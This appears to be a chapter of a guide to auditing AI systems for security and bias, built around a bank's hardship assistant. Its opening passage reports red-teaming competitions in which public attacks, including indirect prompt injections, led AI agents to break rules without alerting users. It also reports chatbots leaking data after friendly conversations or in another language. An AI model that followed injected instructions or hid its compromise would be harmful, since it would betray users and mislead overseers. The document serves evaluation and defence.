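Competitions produce far more attempted attacks than a company's own exercise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the public attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplace settings. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts, or about 3%, got an agent to break a rule. When the researchers turned the strongest attacks into a test set, most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

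A 2026 successor, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, focused on prompt injections in the material an agent reads. An attack counted only if it worked and the agent gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Contestants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Even 0.5% is a problem for a bank whose agent reads letters from anyone, because an attacker who sent 100 letters, each with that chance of working, would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

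The overall success rate was about 3% in both competitions, but the tasks and the rules for success differed, so the similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve. Contestants competed for prizes by attacking models in simulated workplaces, and newer models have since replaced those. Gray Swan, which hosted the contests, sells AI security products.

### Failures after release

Incident records show what went wrong after testing, or where nobody tested. OWASP drew on 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. A collection that large can help the bank decide which attacks to try first, but it can't show how often applications fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. People are also more likely to report a dramatic leak than a poor answer to a customer.

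In 2026 surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, 42% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that the tests had missed failures. This is the share of respondents who reported any missed failure, not the share of failures that tests missed. Organisations that watch their systems closely after release are also more likely to notice missed failures, which could make careful organisations look worse than careless ones.

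The published tests suggest some ways that testing can miss failures. City Developments' chatbot leaked data only after a friendly conversation, and the manufacturer's chatbot disclosed information in Chinese that it withheld in English. A short test in one language could have missed either leak.

### How many findings get fixed

The City Developments case is one of the few published accounts of a repair. After the company changed its chatbot, Knovel ran the tests again. The chatbot no longer leaked the restricted data, and its figures had become consistent. But it now refused to explain how it had reached an answer, something it had done properly before. Knovel caught this because it reran every test, including those the chatbot had already passed. The two rounds took Knovel about 240 hours and the company about 50. The study doesn't report how long the faults remained unfixed.

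Broader figures are scarce. Cobalt, a company that sells security testing, reported in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that customers had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws its testers found in generative AI applications, compared with 69% across all the kinds of system it tested. The gap may arise partly because some AI flaws lie in a model that only the provider can change. The figures cover only customers who chose to pay Cobalt for a test, and they predate the current generation of agents.

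An organisation can calculate its own fix rate from the owner, deadline and retest result in each finding's record. Suppose the bank's testers raise 12 findings, developers mark nine as repaired by the deadline, and seven of those pass a retest. The developers might report a fix rate of 75%, but the bank has evidence for only 58%. The bank should also tell its risk committee the age of the oldest serious finding, since a good average can hide one dangerous fault that has been open for a year.

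## Auditing where data comes from and whom it covers

A red team can show that an assistant handles Polish letters badly without discovering why. One possible reason is that the assistant's data contains very few Polish letters. A data audit that looks for such gaps has five steps:

1. List every dataset that the system depends on.
2. Find out where each one came from, whether the people in it consented, and what its licence allows.
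3. Define the population that the system will serve.
4. Measure how well the data covers that population.
5. Record the gaps and what the organisation decided to do about each one.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, advises organisations in its *Data and data governance guideline* (2025) to establish what information a system needs before they collect any. The bank might decide that its hardship assistant needs examples of customers living on a pension, then notice that it has hardly any. Auditors who start with the existing data are less likely to notice such a gap.

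### Listing the datasets

The bank's list might look like this:

| Dataset | How the bank or provider uses it | Where it came from | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider built the model from it | Unknown to the bank | The provider |
| 4,000 past hardship cases | The bank fine-tuned the model on them, which means training it further on the bank's own examples | The bank's case files | The bank |
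| Retrieval corpus | The assistant looks up policy in it | The bank's policy department | The bank |
| 1,000 test letters | The bank tested the assistant on them | An archive of old letters | The bank |
| Logs | Staff investigate complaints with them, and may train later versions on them | The live assistant | A few authorised staff |

A data audit should include an AI assistant's logs because its replies can become training data for later versions. If a bank's assistant gives older customers worse repayment plans this year, and the bank fine-tunes next year's version on those plans, the new version may repeat the pattern.

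Auditors should keep the figures for each dataset separate. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) describes an audit of synthetic speech that distinguished all the generated records, the 113 recordings staff had selected for review, and the training data, which excluded records with deliberate errors. The auditors never used a count from one group as the denominator for another. Likewise, auditors at the bank cannot infer the share of older customers among the 4,000 past cases from their share among the 1,000 test letters.

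They should also check whether the same material appears in two datasets. The Australian government's *Statement 19* requires its agencies to keep training data separate from test data. If 300 of the bank's test letters are also among the past cases, the assistant will probably do better on those 300 than on new letters, and the test will overstate its performance. Overlap can be hard to spot when datasets have different names. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, audited 39 collections of faked speech and found that many drew on the same genuine recordings. A detector trained on one collection and tested on another may therefore be tested on voices that were in its training data.

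### Origin, consent and licence

For each dataset, auditors need to know who collected it, when and why, and what the collectors told the people in it. The bank's customers wrote their letters to get help with a debt, and nobody told them that the bank would use the letters to train software. That doesn't automatically make the training unlawful, but the bank needs a legal basis for it and should record that basis.

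Dataset creators often don't document how they collected their data. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators described them as diverse. For 13 of the 21 datasets gathered in real-world settings, the creators left out details such as who collected the data, where and when.

Licences also cause problems. For *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues identified 175 audio datasets in recent research and examined nine large or popular ones closely. Three had licences that allow almost any use, but the terms of the other six might prevent a company from training on them or selling the result. The researchers also listened to samples and, in a dataset of YouTube clips, found children talking to the camera in old videos that few people had watched. The uploader's licence doesn't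 show that the child in a video consented. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) call it a common mistake to assume that an open licence settles questions of privacy.

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built a dataset, FHIBE, with consent from the start. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, and Sony tries to replace withdrawn pictures with similar ones. The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times the local minimum wage.

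Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept about a third of them. It spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. A large company can afford this for a test set, but not for the many millions of images it might use to train a model.

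The bank should also plan for customers who object to its use of their letters. It can quickly delete a letter from the test set if its records show which datasets contain it. Removing the letter's influence from a fine-tuned model is harder, and the bank would probably have to fine-tune the model again without that letter.

### When the provider won't disclose its training data

The bank cannot audit the provider's training data if the provider keeps it secret. Secrecy is common in research as well. Agnew and colleagues reviewed audio papers and counted 77 proprietary datasets, only 16 of which had been released.

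A provider that refuses to hand over its data may still answer narrower questions. The bank could ask which languages the data includes, what date it runs to, and whether the provider has measured the model's performance in Polish. The bank should write the answers into the contract, along with a duty for the provider to report changes, and record each refusal to answer as a gap in the audit.

The bank can also test how the model behaves with different groups, using its own letters or a test set built by somebody else. FHIBE is one such test set for systems that process pictures of people. Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on it and found, for example, that software for identifying the parts of a face did worse on older people. Much of the difference came from people with grey or white facial hair. They found this without seeing the models' training data.

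Such tests can't show whether people consented to the use of their data for training, or whether the provider had the right to use it. If those questions matter enough, the bank may have to choose another provider. If the only problem is poor performance in Polish, it can send Polish letters to staff instead of the AI.

### Deciding what "diverse" means

Two teams could audit the same 4,000 cases and both call them diverse, one because the cases cover many kinds of debt and the other because they cover people of many ages. Zhao and colleagues found that dataset creators used the word for anything from dress styles to weather, and that only 52.9% explained why they needed diverse data. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers still don't always specify whether diversity refers to the content, the people in the data or the people who labelled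 it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend a procedure from the social sciences, which the bank could follow like this:

1. Define the idea. For the bank, "diverse" could mean that the cases include the ages, languages and causes of hardship found among its borrowers in arrears.
2. Choose something to count. Date of birth is a good indicator of age. For language, the bank should use the language of the letter, since a Polish surname doesn't show which language someone writes in.
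3. Check that the count is reliable. A second auditor who repeats the work should get much the same result.
4. Check that it is valid, meaning that it measures the intended idea. The bank could compare the language of the letters with the language customers chose when they opened their accounts.

Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images, shows why the second step needs care. Its creators measured geographic diversity by country, using software to infer the country from place names in captions. But "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state, and counting by country hides differences within each one. Outsiders could spot these weaknesses because the creators had stated exactly what they counted.

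A dataset can also grow without becoming more diverse, though its creators tend to assume otherwise. If the bank collected ten times as many letters through its English web form, it would still have none in Polish.

### Measuring coverage

The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the people the system will affect. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Customers over 70 make up 12% of the people the hardship assistant serves but only 5% of the past cases (200 of 4,000), so their ratio is 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42.

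Auditors can use a chi-square test to judge whether chance could explain the gap. If the cases matched the population, 480 would come from customers over 70 and 3,520 from everyone else. For each group, the auditors square the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divide by the expected number, then add the results:

> (200 − 480)² ÷ 480 + (3,800 − 3,520)² ÷ 3,520 = 163.3 + 22.3 ≈ 186

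With two groups, chance alone would produce a figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a figure of 186 practically rules out chance. The test assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not if some customers appear several times.

The chi-square figure is a poor guide to the size of a gap because it grows with the amount of data. With 100 cases and the same percentages, it would be about 4.6. With 40,000 cases, it would be about 9.5 for a group that made up 11.5% of the data instead of 12%, although the group's representation ratio would be 0.96, which is close to 1. The bank should report the ratio as well as the chi-square figure.

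Both figures depend on the population the auditors choose for comparison. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to a stated goal or reference. Suppose people over 70 make up 20% of all the bank's customers, but only 6% of those who wrote in about hardship last year. The same 5% of cases would give a ratio of 0.25 against the first group and 0.83 against the second. The second figure could be misleadingly high, because older borrowers may have phoned or visited a branch instead of writing. The bank should compare the data with the borrowers the assistant is meant to help, including those who have never written.

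Auditors should also check whether the situations in the data differ between groups. Software that detects people in photographs did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in an older dataset. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the FHIBE result for one model to how much of the body was visible. Among images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. Likewise, if most of the bank's cases from older customers involve a bereavement, auditors may mistake the effect of bereavement for the effect of age.

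### When combined groups become too small

*Statement 19* requires Australian agencies to consider people who belong to several groups at once, such as people with disabilities who also belong to a linguistic minority. The requirement is sensible, but each added characteristic leaves fewer records to examine.

Perhaps 50 of the bank's 200 cases from customers over 70 come from women who live alone. If the assistant makes mistakes in five of those cases, its error rate is 10%, and the simple formula gives this margin of error:

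> 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.083, or about 8 percentage points either way

The true rate could therefore be from about 2% to 18%, or from 4% to 21% by the Wilson interval. If the assistant makes mistakes in 5% of other customers' cases, the bank cannot tell whether it really makes more mistakes for these women. The bank would need about 385 cases to reduce the margin of error to 3 percentage points.

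Even a costly dataset such as FHIBE can have too few images in many groups to estimate error rates precisely. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produced 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model makes one mistake on nine images, its error rate is 11%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 44%.

Checking many groups also creates false alarms. If the bank compares 40 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, about two will look unusual even if nothing is wrong. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and required stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grew.

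The bank can oversample small groups when it builds its test set. Otherwise it can merge similar groups or have people read every case. If none of this is possible, it should report that it has too few cases to judge, just as red teamers should report the areas they didn't test.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Many datasets don't record details such as the age of the people in them. None of the nine audio datasets examined in *Sound Check* documented speakers' race, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. The researchers instead counted words in the transcripts and found that "man" appeared two to ten times as often as "woman" in all but one dataset. This is indirect evidence, because it shows whom people talked about, not who was speaking.

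Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, tried a more direct method on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. Three people labelled every face by skin type and gender, which gave the researchers a full set of answers to check their method against. The method works as follows:

1. People label a small part of the dataset by hand.
2. Software learns from those labels and predicts skin type for the remaining faces. Other ready-made software predicts age and gender.
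3. The auditors measure how often the software is wrong. For skin type, it was right 76% of the time on the generated faces and at most 65% of the time on the celebrities.
4. They randomly change some of the predicted labels, in proportion to the error rate, and compare the groups again. They repeat this many times and take the middle result.
5. They use three statistical tests and go with the majority.

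The researchers concluded that 100 to 1,000 manual labels are enough. When they compared the datasets with the world's population, 20 of 135 comparisons showed no significant gap after the correction for software errors, compared with six without it. For the generated faces, the corrected method wrongly reported a gap in four of 75 such comparisons. It was less reliable for comparing men with women, where it wrongly reported a gap in 11 of 70 comparisons, and those results became stable only with about 1,000 labels.

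The audit found some large imbalances. Among the celebrities, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men. But the researchers designed the method to avoid false alarms so that people would be willing to use it. They accept that it will miss some real gaps, so a dataset that passes may still be unbalanced.

The choice of reference population also affected the results. The creators of the generated faces had aimed for nearly equal numbers from four ethnic categories, so the faces predictably didn't match the world's population. Neither equal numbers nor the world's population would be a suitable target for a bank with customers in one country.

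### Measuring groups while protecting sensitive data

To check whether the assistant treats ethnic groups equally, the bank needs to know customers' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a clash between data protection law and the law against discrimination. In the EU AI Act, *Article 4a* now offers a limited way through. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they meet six conditions:

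1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. They limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can see it, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives or sees it.
5. They delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.
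6. They record why they needed it and why other data would not have worked.

Deployers, and providers of other systems, may do the same under the same safeguards when the bias could cause serious harm, such as unlawful discrimination. The article doesn't require them to look for such bias. Before the EU adopted the change, its data protection authorities had asked it to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*.

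The fourth and fifth conditions make auditing harder. The fourth seems to prevent the bank from sending the data to an outside auditor, and the fifth may mean the bank no longer has the same data when it wants to repeat the check a year later. Australia's *Statement 19* instead tells agencies to keep sensitive and protected data in their test sets to check for bias, though it doesn't specify for how long.

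The bank can avoid much of the conflict. The special categories of data include ethnicity, religion and health, but not age, so the bank can use dates of birth under the ordinary data protection rules. It can also reuse the red team's matched letters, changing only a name or a detail of family life. But invented letters can't show who is missing from the 4,000 real cases. To find out, the bank could ask a sample of customers to state their ethnicity voluntarily, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

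Guessing people's demographics from names or photographs is a poor way to check whom a dataset covers. The guesses are often wrong, and Xiang and colleagues warn that they can entrench stereotypes and hurt the people concerned.

Published results can also reveal personal information. Sony collected details of disability and pregnancy for FHIBE but released only totals. The bank should also release only totals and hide very small groups, because a table showing one refusal among two blind customers over 80 could identify somebody.

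### Languages in the retrieval corpus and the test set

English dominates many datasets. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages Agnew and colleagues examined, 50 were entirely in English. Agnew and colleagues cite OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, whose developers blamed its poor performance in many languages on training data that was mostly English. The imbalance is avoidable. Mozilla's Common Voice, which volunteers record, has 24,424 hours of speech in other languages and 3,507 in English.

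A dataset can also cover a language without covering everyone who speaks it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a collection of English-language tweets from six countries, which left out English speakers in places such as Botswana and Singapore.

The number of common questions a retrieval corpus can answer in each language is a better measure of coverage than the number of documents. A bank might have 300 documents in Polish, nearly all about mortgages. Auditors could take the 50 questions that customers in arrears ask most often and look for a current answer to each in both English and Polish. If they find 48 in English and 20 in Polish, the bank knows which answers to translate. They should also check the dates, since a bank that updates its English policy first may leave Polish-speaking customers with last year's fees.

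Then they should send each question in Polish and see which documents the assistant retrieves, because a correct English document is little use if the assistant can't find it from a Polish question.

The bank's test set contains no Polish letters because nobody kept them. Translating 200 English letters is an easy way to start, but Polish customers may raise issues that don't appear in the English letters, such as income from abroad. The bank should add real Polish letters as they arrive.

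### What the EU and Australia require

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the data rules for high-risk systems, which will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027. Providers must examine where data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data represents, look for gaps and harmful biases, and work out how to address them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used.

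| Subject | EU, Article 10 | Australia, Statement 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems | Government agencies |
| Coverage | Data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose | Agencies must measure how well data represents the true population |
| People in several groups at once | Not named | Agencies must consider them |
| Retrieval corpus | Not named | Agencies should build high-quality reference data |

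Neither text gives a minimum representation ratio. A European standard on bias, prEN 18283, may make the EU duty more specific, and its draft opened for comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, argues that weak transparency and oversight still leave companies with considerable power to decide what is fair. Until there is a standard, the bank has to set its own limit. For example, it might investigate any group whose ratio falls below 0.8 and explain why it chose that figure.

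How much of Article 10 applies to the bank depends partly on how it built the assistant. If developing a system involves no training, the rules cover only the test data. Because the bank fine-tuned its model, the 4,000 past cases probably count as training data. The retrieval corpus is harder to classify. AESIA points out that deployers must ensure any input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose, and input data may include the documents a system looks up. The bank should audit the corpus anyway, because the assistant relies on it in every reply about policy.

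### Recording gaps and decisions

The final step is to write down each gap so that somebody can act on it. The speech audit in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* used six fields for each finding. The first six rows below adapt them to the bank, and the last two add a decision and an owner:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | The 4,000 past cases used for fine-tuning |
| Unit counted | One case, which may contain several letters |
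| Check | Share of customers over 70, compared with borrowers in arrears |
| Finding | 5% against 12%, a representation ratio of 0.42 |
| Risk | Repayment plans that overlook pensions or the cost of care |
| What the finding supports | The data contains too few older customers |
| Decision | Add cases from the telephone team, and send these customers to staff until a retest |
| Owner and deadline | The head of hardship lending, 60 days |

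The bank would need 318 more cases from customers over 70 to bring them up to 12% of the data. It could instead give the 200 cases it already has from these customers about 2.6 times as much weight in training, but that would not add any new circumstances to the data.

A good record also includes what its creators tried and failed to do. In the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups, but ended up with too few older people and too many younger ones. They also disclose that participants had to pass a short English test, and that residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. Someone choosing a test set for a product to be used in China or Texas can see this gap before relying on the benchmark.

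The entry on what a finding supports matters most when the record is read by managers who did not do the audit. A ratio of 0.42 doesn't show that the assistant treats older customers worse. The assistant may serve these customers well despite having few examples, or it may treat them badly because staff made poor decisions in the 200 cases it learned from.

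## Auditing labels, proxies and unequal errors

Even if the bank finds the missing cases, so that customers over 70 make up 12% of both its data and the people its hardship assistant serves, the assistant could still learn a wrong rule from those cases. Each case has a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to reproduce, and the label may measure something other than what the bank cares about. Staff may disagree about which label a case should have. A harmless-looking field may also stand in for a protected trait, a characteristic such as age or ethnicity that discrimination law covers. Counting the people in the data won't reveal these faults, so each needs its own test.

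### When the label measures the wrong thing

The bank might label a repayment plan as successful if the customer makes every payment for six months. Payment records are easy to look up, but a pensioner may keep up the payments by turning off the heating. The assistant would then learn to offer more plans like that.

To test a label, auditors choose a better measure of what the organisation wants, even if it is too expensive to collect for every case. They then compare that measure between groups, using cases with the same label or score. The bank could phone 100 older and 100 younger customers with "successful" plans and ask whether they went without food, heating or medicine to pay. If 27 older customers and eight younger ones say yes, the label hides more harm to older people.

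US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra care. In a well-known study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. They had access to its inputs, scores and goal, which outside auditors seldom see, and to the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

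The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

Auditors who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so software that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill they were. The researchers point to earlier evidence that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes can all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

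The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

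Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that a person who sees a biased score will correct it.

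A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. The researchers therefore also compared test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### When people disagree about the label

Suppose two members of the bank's staff each read the same 100 letters and mark ten as showing distress. They agree on 86 letters, which sounds good. But two people who each marked ten letters at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

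> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An assistant trained on these labels would be learning largely from noise.

Auditors should also check whether labels differ between groups of labellers. They can ask people of different ages to label the same letters separately and record who gave each label. If staff over 60 mark 25 of 100 letters from older customers as distressed and staff under 40 mark 12, the younger staff may be missing understated phrases such as "managing as best I can". A majority vote would hide this difference, just as it can hide a minority's view of an insulting chatbot reply. The bank could have debt advisers decide the disputed labels and write down their reasons.

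Labellers may also be reacting to who the customer is rather than what the letter says. Auditors can test for this by changing only the age stated in a letter, giving the two versions to different labellers, and repeating this with enough letters to see whether the labels shift.

### When a field stands in for a protected trait

Deleting customers' ages doesn't stop a model from using age, because other data can indicate it. Suppose 120 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers are over 70, and 60% of them receive paper statements, compared with 8% of the other borrowers. Paper statements then go to 72 borrowers over 70 and about 70 younger ones. A borrower who receives them has about a 51% chance of being over 70, compared with 12% for all borrowers.

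Auditors can look for such fields by training a simple model to guess the trait from everything else in the data. If it guesses much better than chance, the fields reveal the trait, perhaps only in combination. The auditors then change one field at a time and run the assistant again. If switching a customer to paper statements leads to a worse repayment plan, the bank should remove that field unless it has a good reason to use it. Income also reveals something about age, for example, but the bank can't work out an affordable plan without it.

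Deciding whether to include a field is harder when the label is faulty too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information can then hurt, although many developers give a model every available field on the theory that it can't. The paper recommends leaving out a field if, after accounting for the other fields, it is linked to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions.

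Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but only one may live in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. Adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

The researchers also tried this on a public version of the hospital data, which contains artificial records that resemble the real ones. They trained one model on 150 fields and another on the 128 that described current health, using cost as the label for both. The model with fewer fields found more high-need patients at every programme size they tried, and enrolled more Black patients. Usually nobody has recorded the true outcome, so the researchers suggest collecting it for a small sample, as the bank would do with its phone calls.

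### Comparing approvals and errors

Auditors also have to check the assistant's decisions. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 requests for lower payments from customers aged 70 or under and 1,000 from customers over 70. The assistant approved 300 of the first group and 210 of the second. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. For customers over 70, it is 21% ÷ 30%, or 0.70.

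The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. New York City's law on hiring tools also relies on impact ratios. The bank's 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82, so the true ratio could be just above 0.80, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The ratio doesn't show whether the assistant made mistakes, since fewer of the older customers might have qualified. To find out, the bank has staff review all 2,000 files against its policy without seeing the customers' ages or the assistant's decisions. They find that 350 customers in each group qualified:

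| | Aged 70 or under | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 210 |
| Qualified but refused | 70 | 154 |
| Approved but not qualified | 20 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 21% |
| Share of qualified customers refused | 20% | 44% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Older customers who qualified were more than twice as likely to be refused as other qualified customers. But a manager who checked only the approved cases would find the same error rate in both groups, because those cases don't include the people who were wrongly refused.

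The measures can disagree in other ways. If only 245 older customers had qualified and the assistant had refused 49 of them, it could still have approved 210 older customers in total. The impact ratio would be 0.70, but both groups would have a wrongful refusal rate of 20%. If the assistant instead refused 154 of 350 qualified older customers and approved 104 who did not qualify, it would approve 300 people in each group. The impact ratio would then be 1, but the assistant would have refused 44% of the older customers who qualified.

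The bank should calculate both the impact ratio and the error rates, because the error rates depend on the policy the reviewers apply. If the policy requires a payslip, reviewers will record many pensioners as unqualified and count their refusals as correct. The impact ratio would still show the gap in approvals, and someone could then question the policy.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had to choose between such measures for Smart Check, a model begun in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigations can involve bank statements and home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real problems, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

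Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 fields and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

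The city first ran Smart Check on recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports compared its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
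| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this comparison warranted investigation. When those rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

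The city reweighted its training data to correct the bias. Among the cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse for the other cases. Most of the gap disappeared on the test data.

In the summer of 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was little better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

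The reason for the reversal is unclear. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low for live applicants, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Some of the change could be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 146 were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

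The city had also tried to correct only one kind of bias. Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city hadn't checked for.

An advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates objected to the whole project in 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some fields at the council's suggestion but continued with the project. When it withdrew the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

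### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Amsterdam tested its model unusually thoroughly. Audits by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, give a broader picture of ordinary practice. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff, so the results depend heavily on what the companies had recorded.

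The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that many suppliers tested for bias, often using the four-fifths rule. But several guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. They could guess only broad categories such as "Asian", and generally couldn't show that the guesses were accurate enough to detect bias. Many candidates didn't know that the companies had inferred this information. The ICO recommended asking candidates directly, for example in an optional survey after the recruitment process.

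One company had an outside firm test its search tool for bias, but only on artificial data. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter by those guesses. Another supplier launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random".

The regulator made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The regulator later checked on the companies with the most serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had started work, but it didn't publish figures showing whether their tools had become less biased.

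In March 2026 the ICO followed up with employers who use such tools. Its *Recruitment rewired* is based on voluntary conversations with more than 30 of them, not an audit. Many were probably letting software make decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also found that many hadn't fully assessed whether their use of the tools was fair or considered whether the results were biased, although a few regularly reviewed their results for bias.

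The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* gives the example of an employer whose chat-based test rates candidates red, amber or green. There was no evidence that the employer tracked how often candidates rated red went on to get a job offer. Without that figure, the employer can't tell whether its staff ever overrule the tool. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations, all of which promised to improve, and suggests monthly bias reviews. An employer with few applicants would need to combine several months of data, because one or two decisions could change its impact ratio sharply.

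### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias, and each has its own way of failing:

| Remedy | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The old label measures the wrong thing, or staff applied it unevenly | The new label may contain some of the same bias |
| Reweighting | Past decisions favoured one group | It may not work on live cases, and can make things worse for groups nobody checked |
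| More data | The model has seen too few cases from a group | More cases with a bad label reinforce the wrong rule |
| Changed threshold | The scores are sound but the cut-off is not | Fewer errors of one kind can mean more of another |
| Withdrawal | Nothing else works, or the system should not exist | Whatever replaces it may be biased too |

New labels address the cause most directly, but at ten minutes a file, the bank's review of 2,000 applications would take one person about 333 hours. The bank could use the results to retrain the assistant as well as to audit it, if it sets aside some reviewed files for testing.

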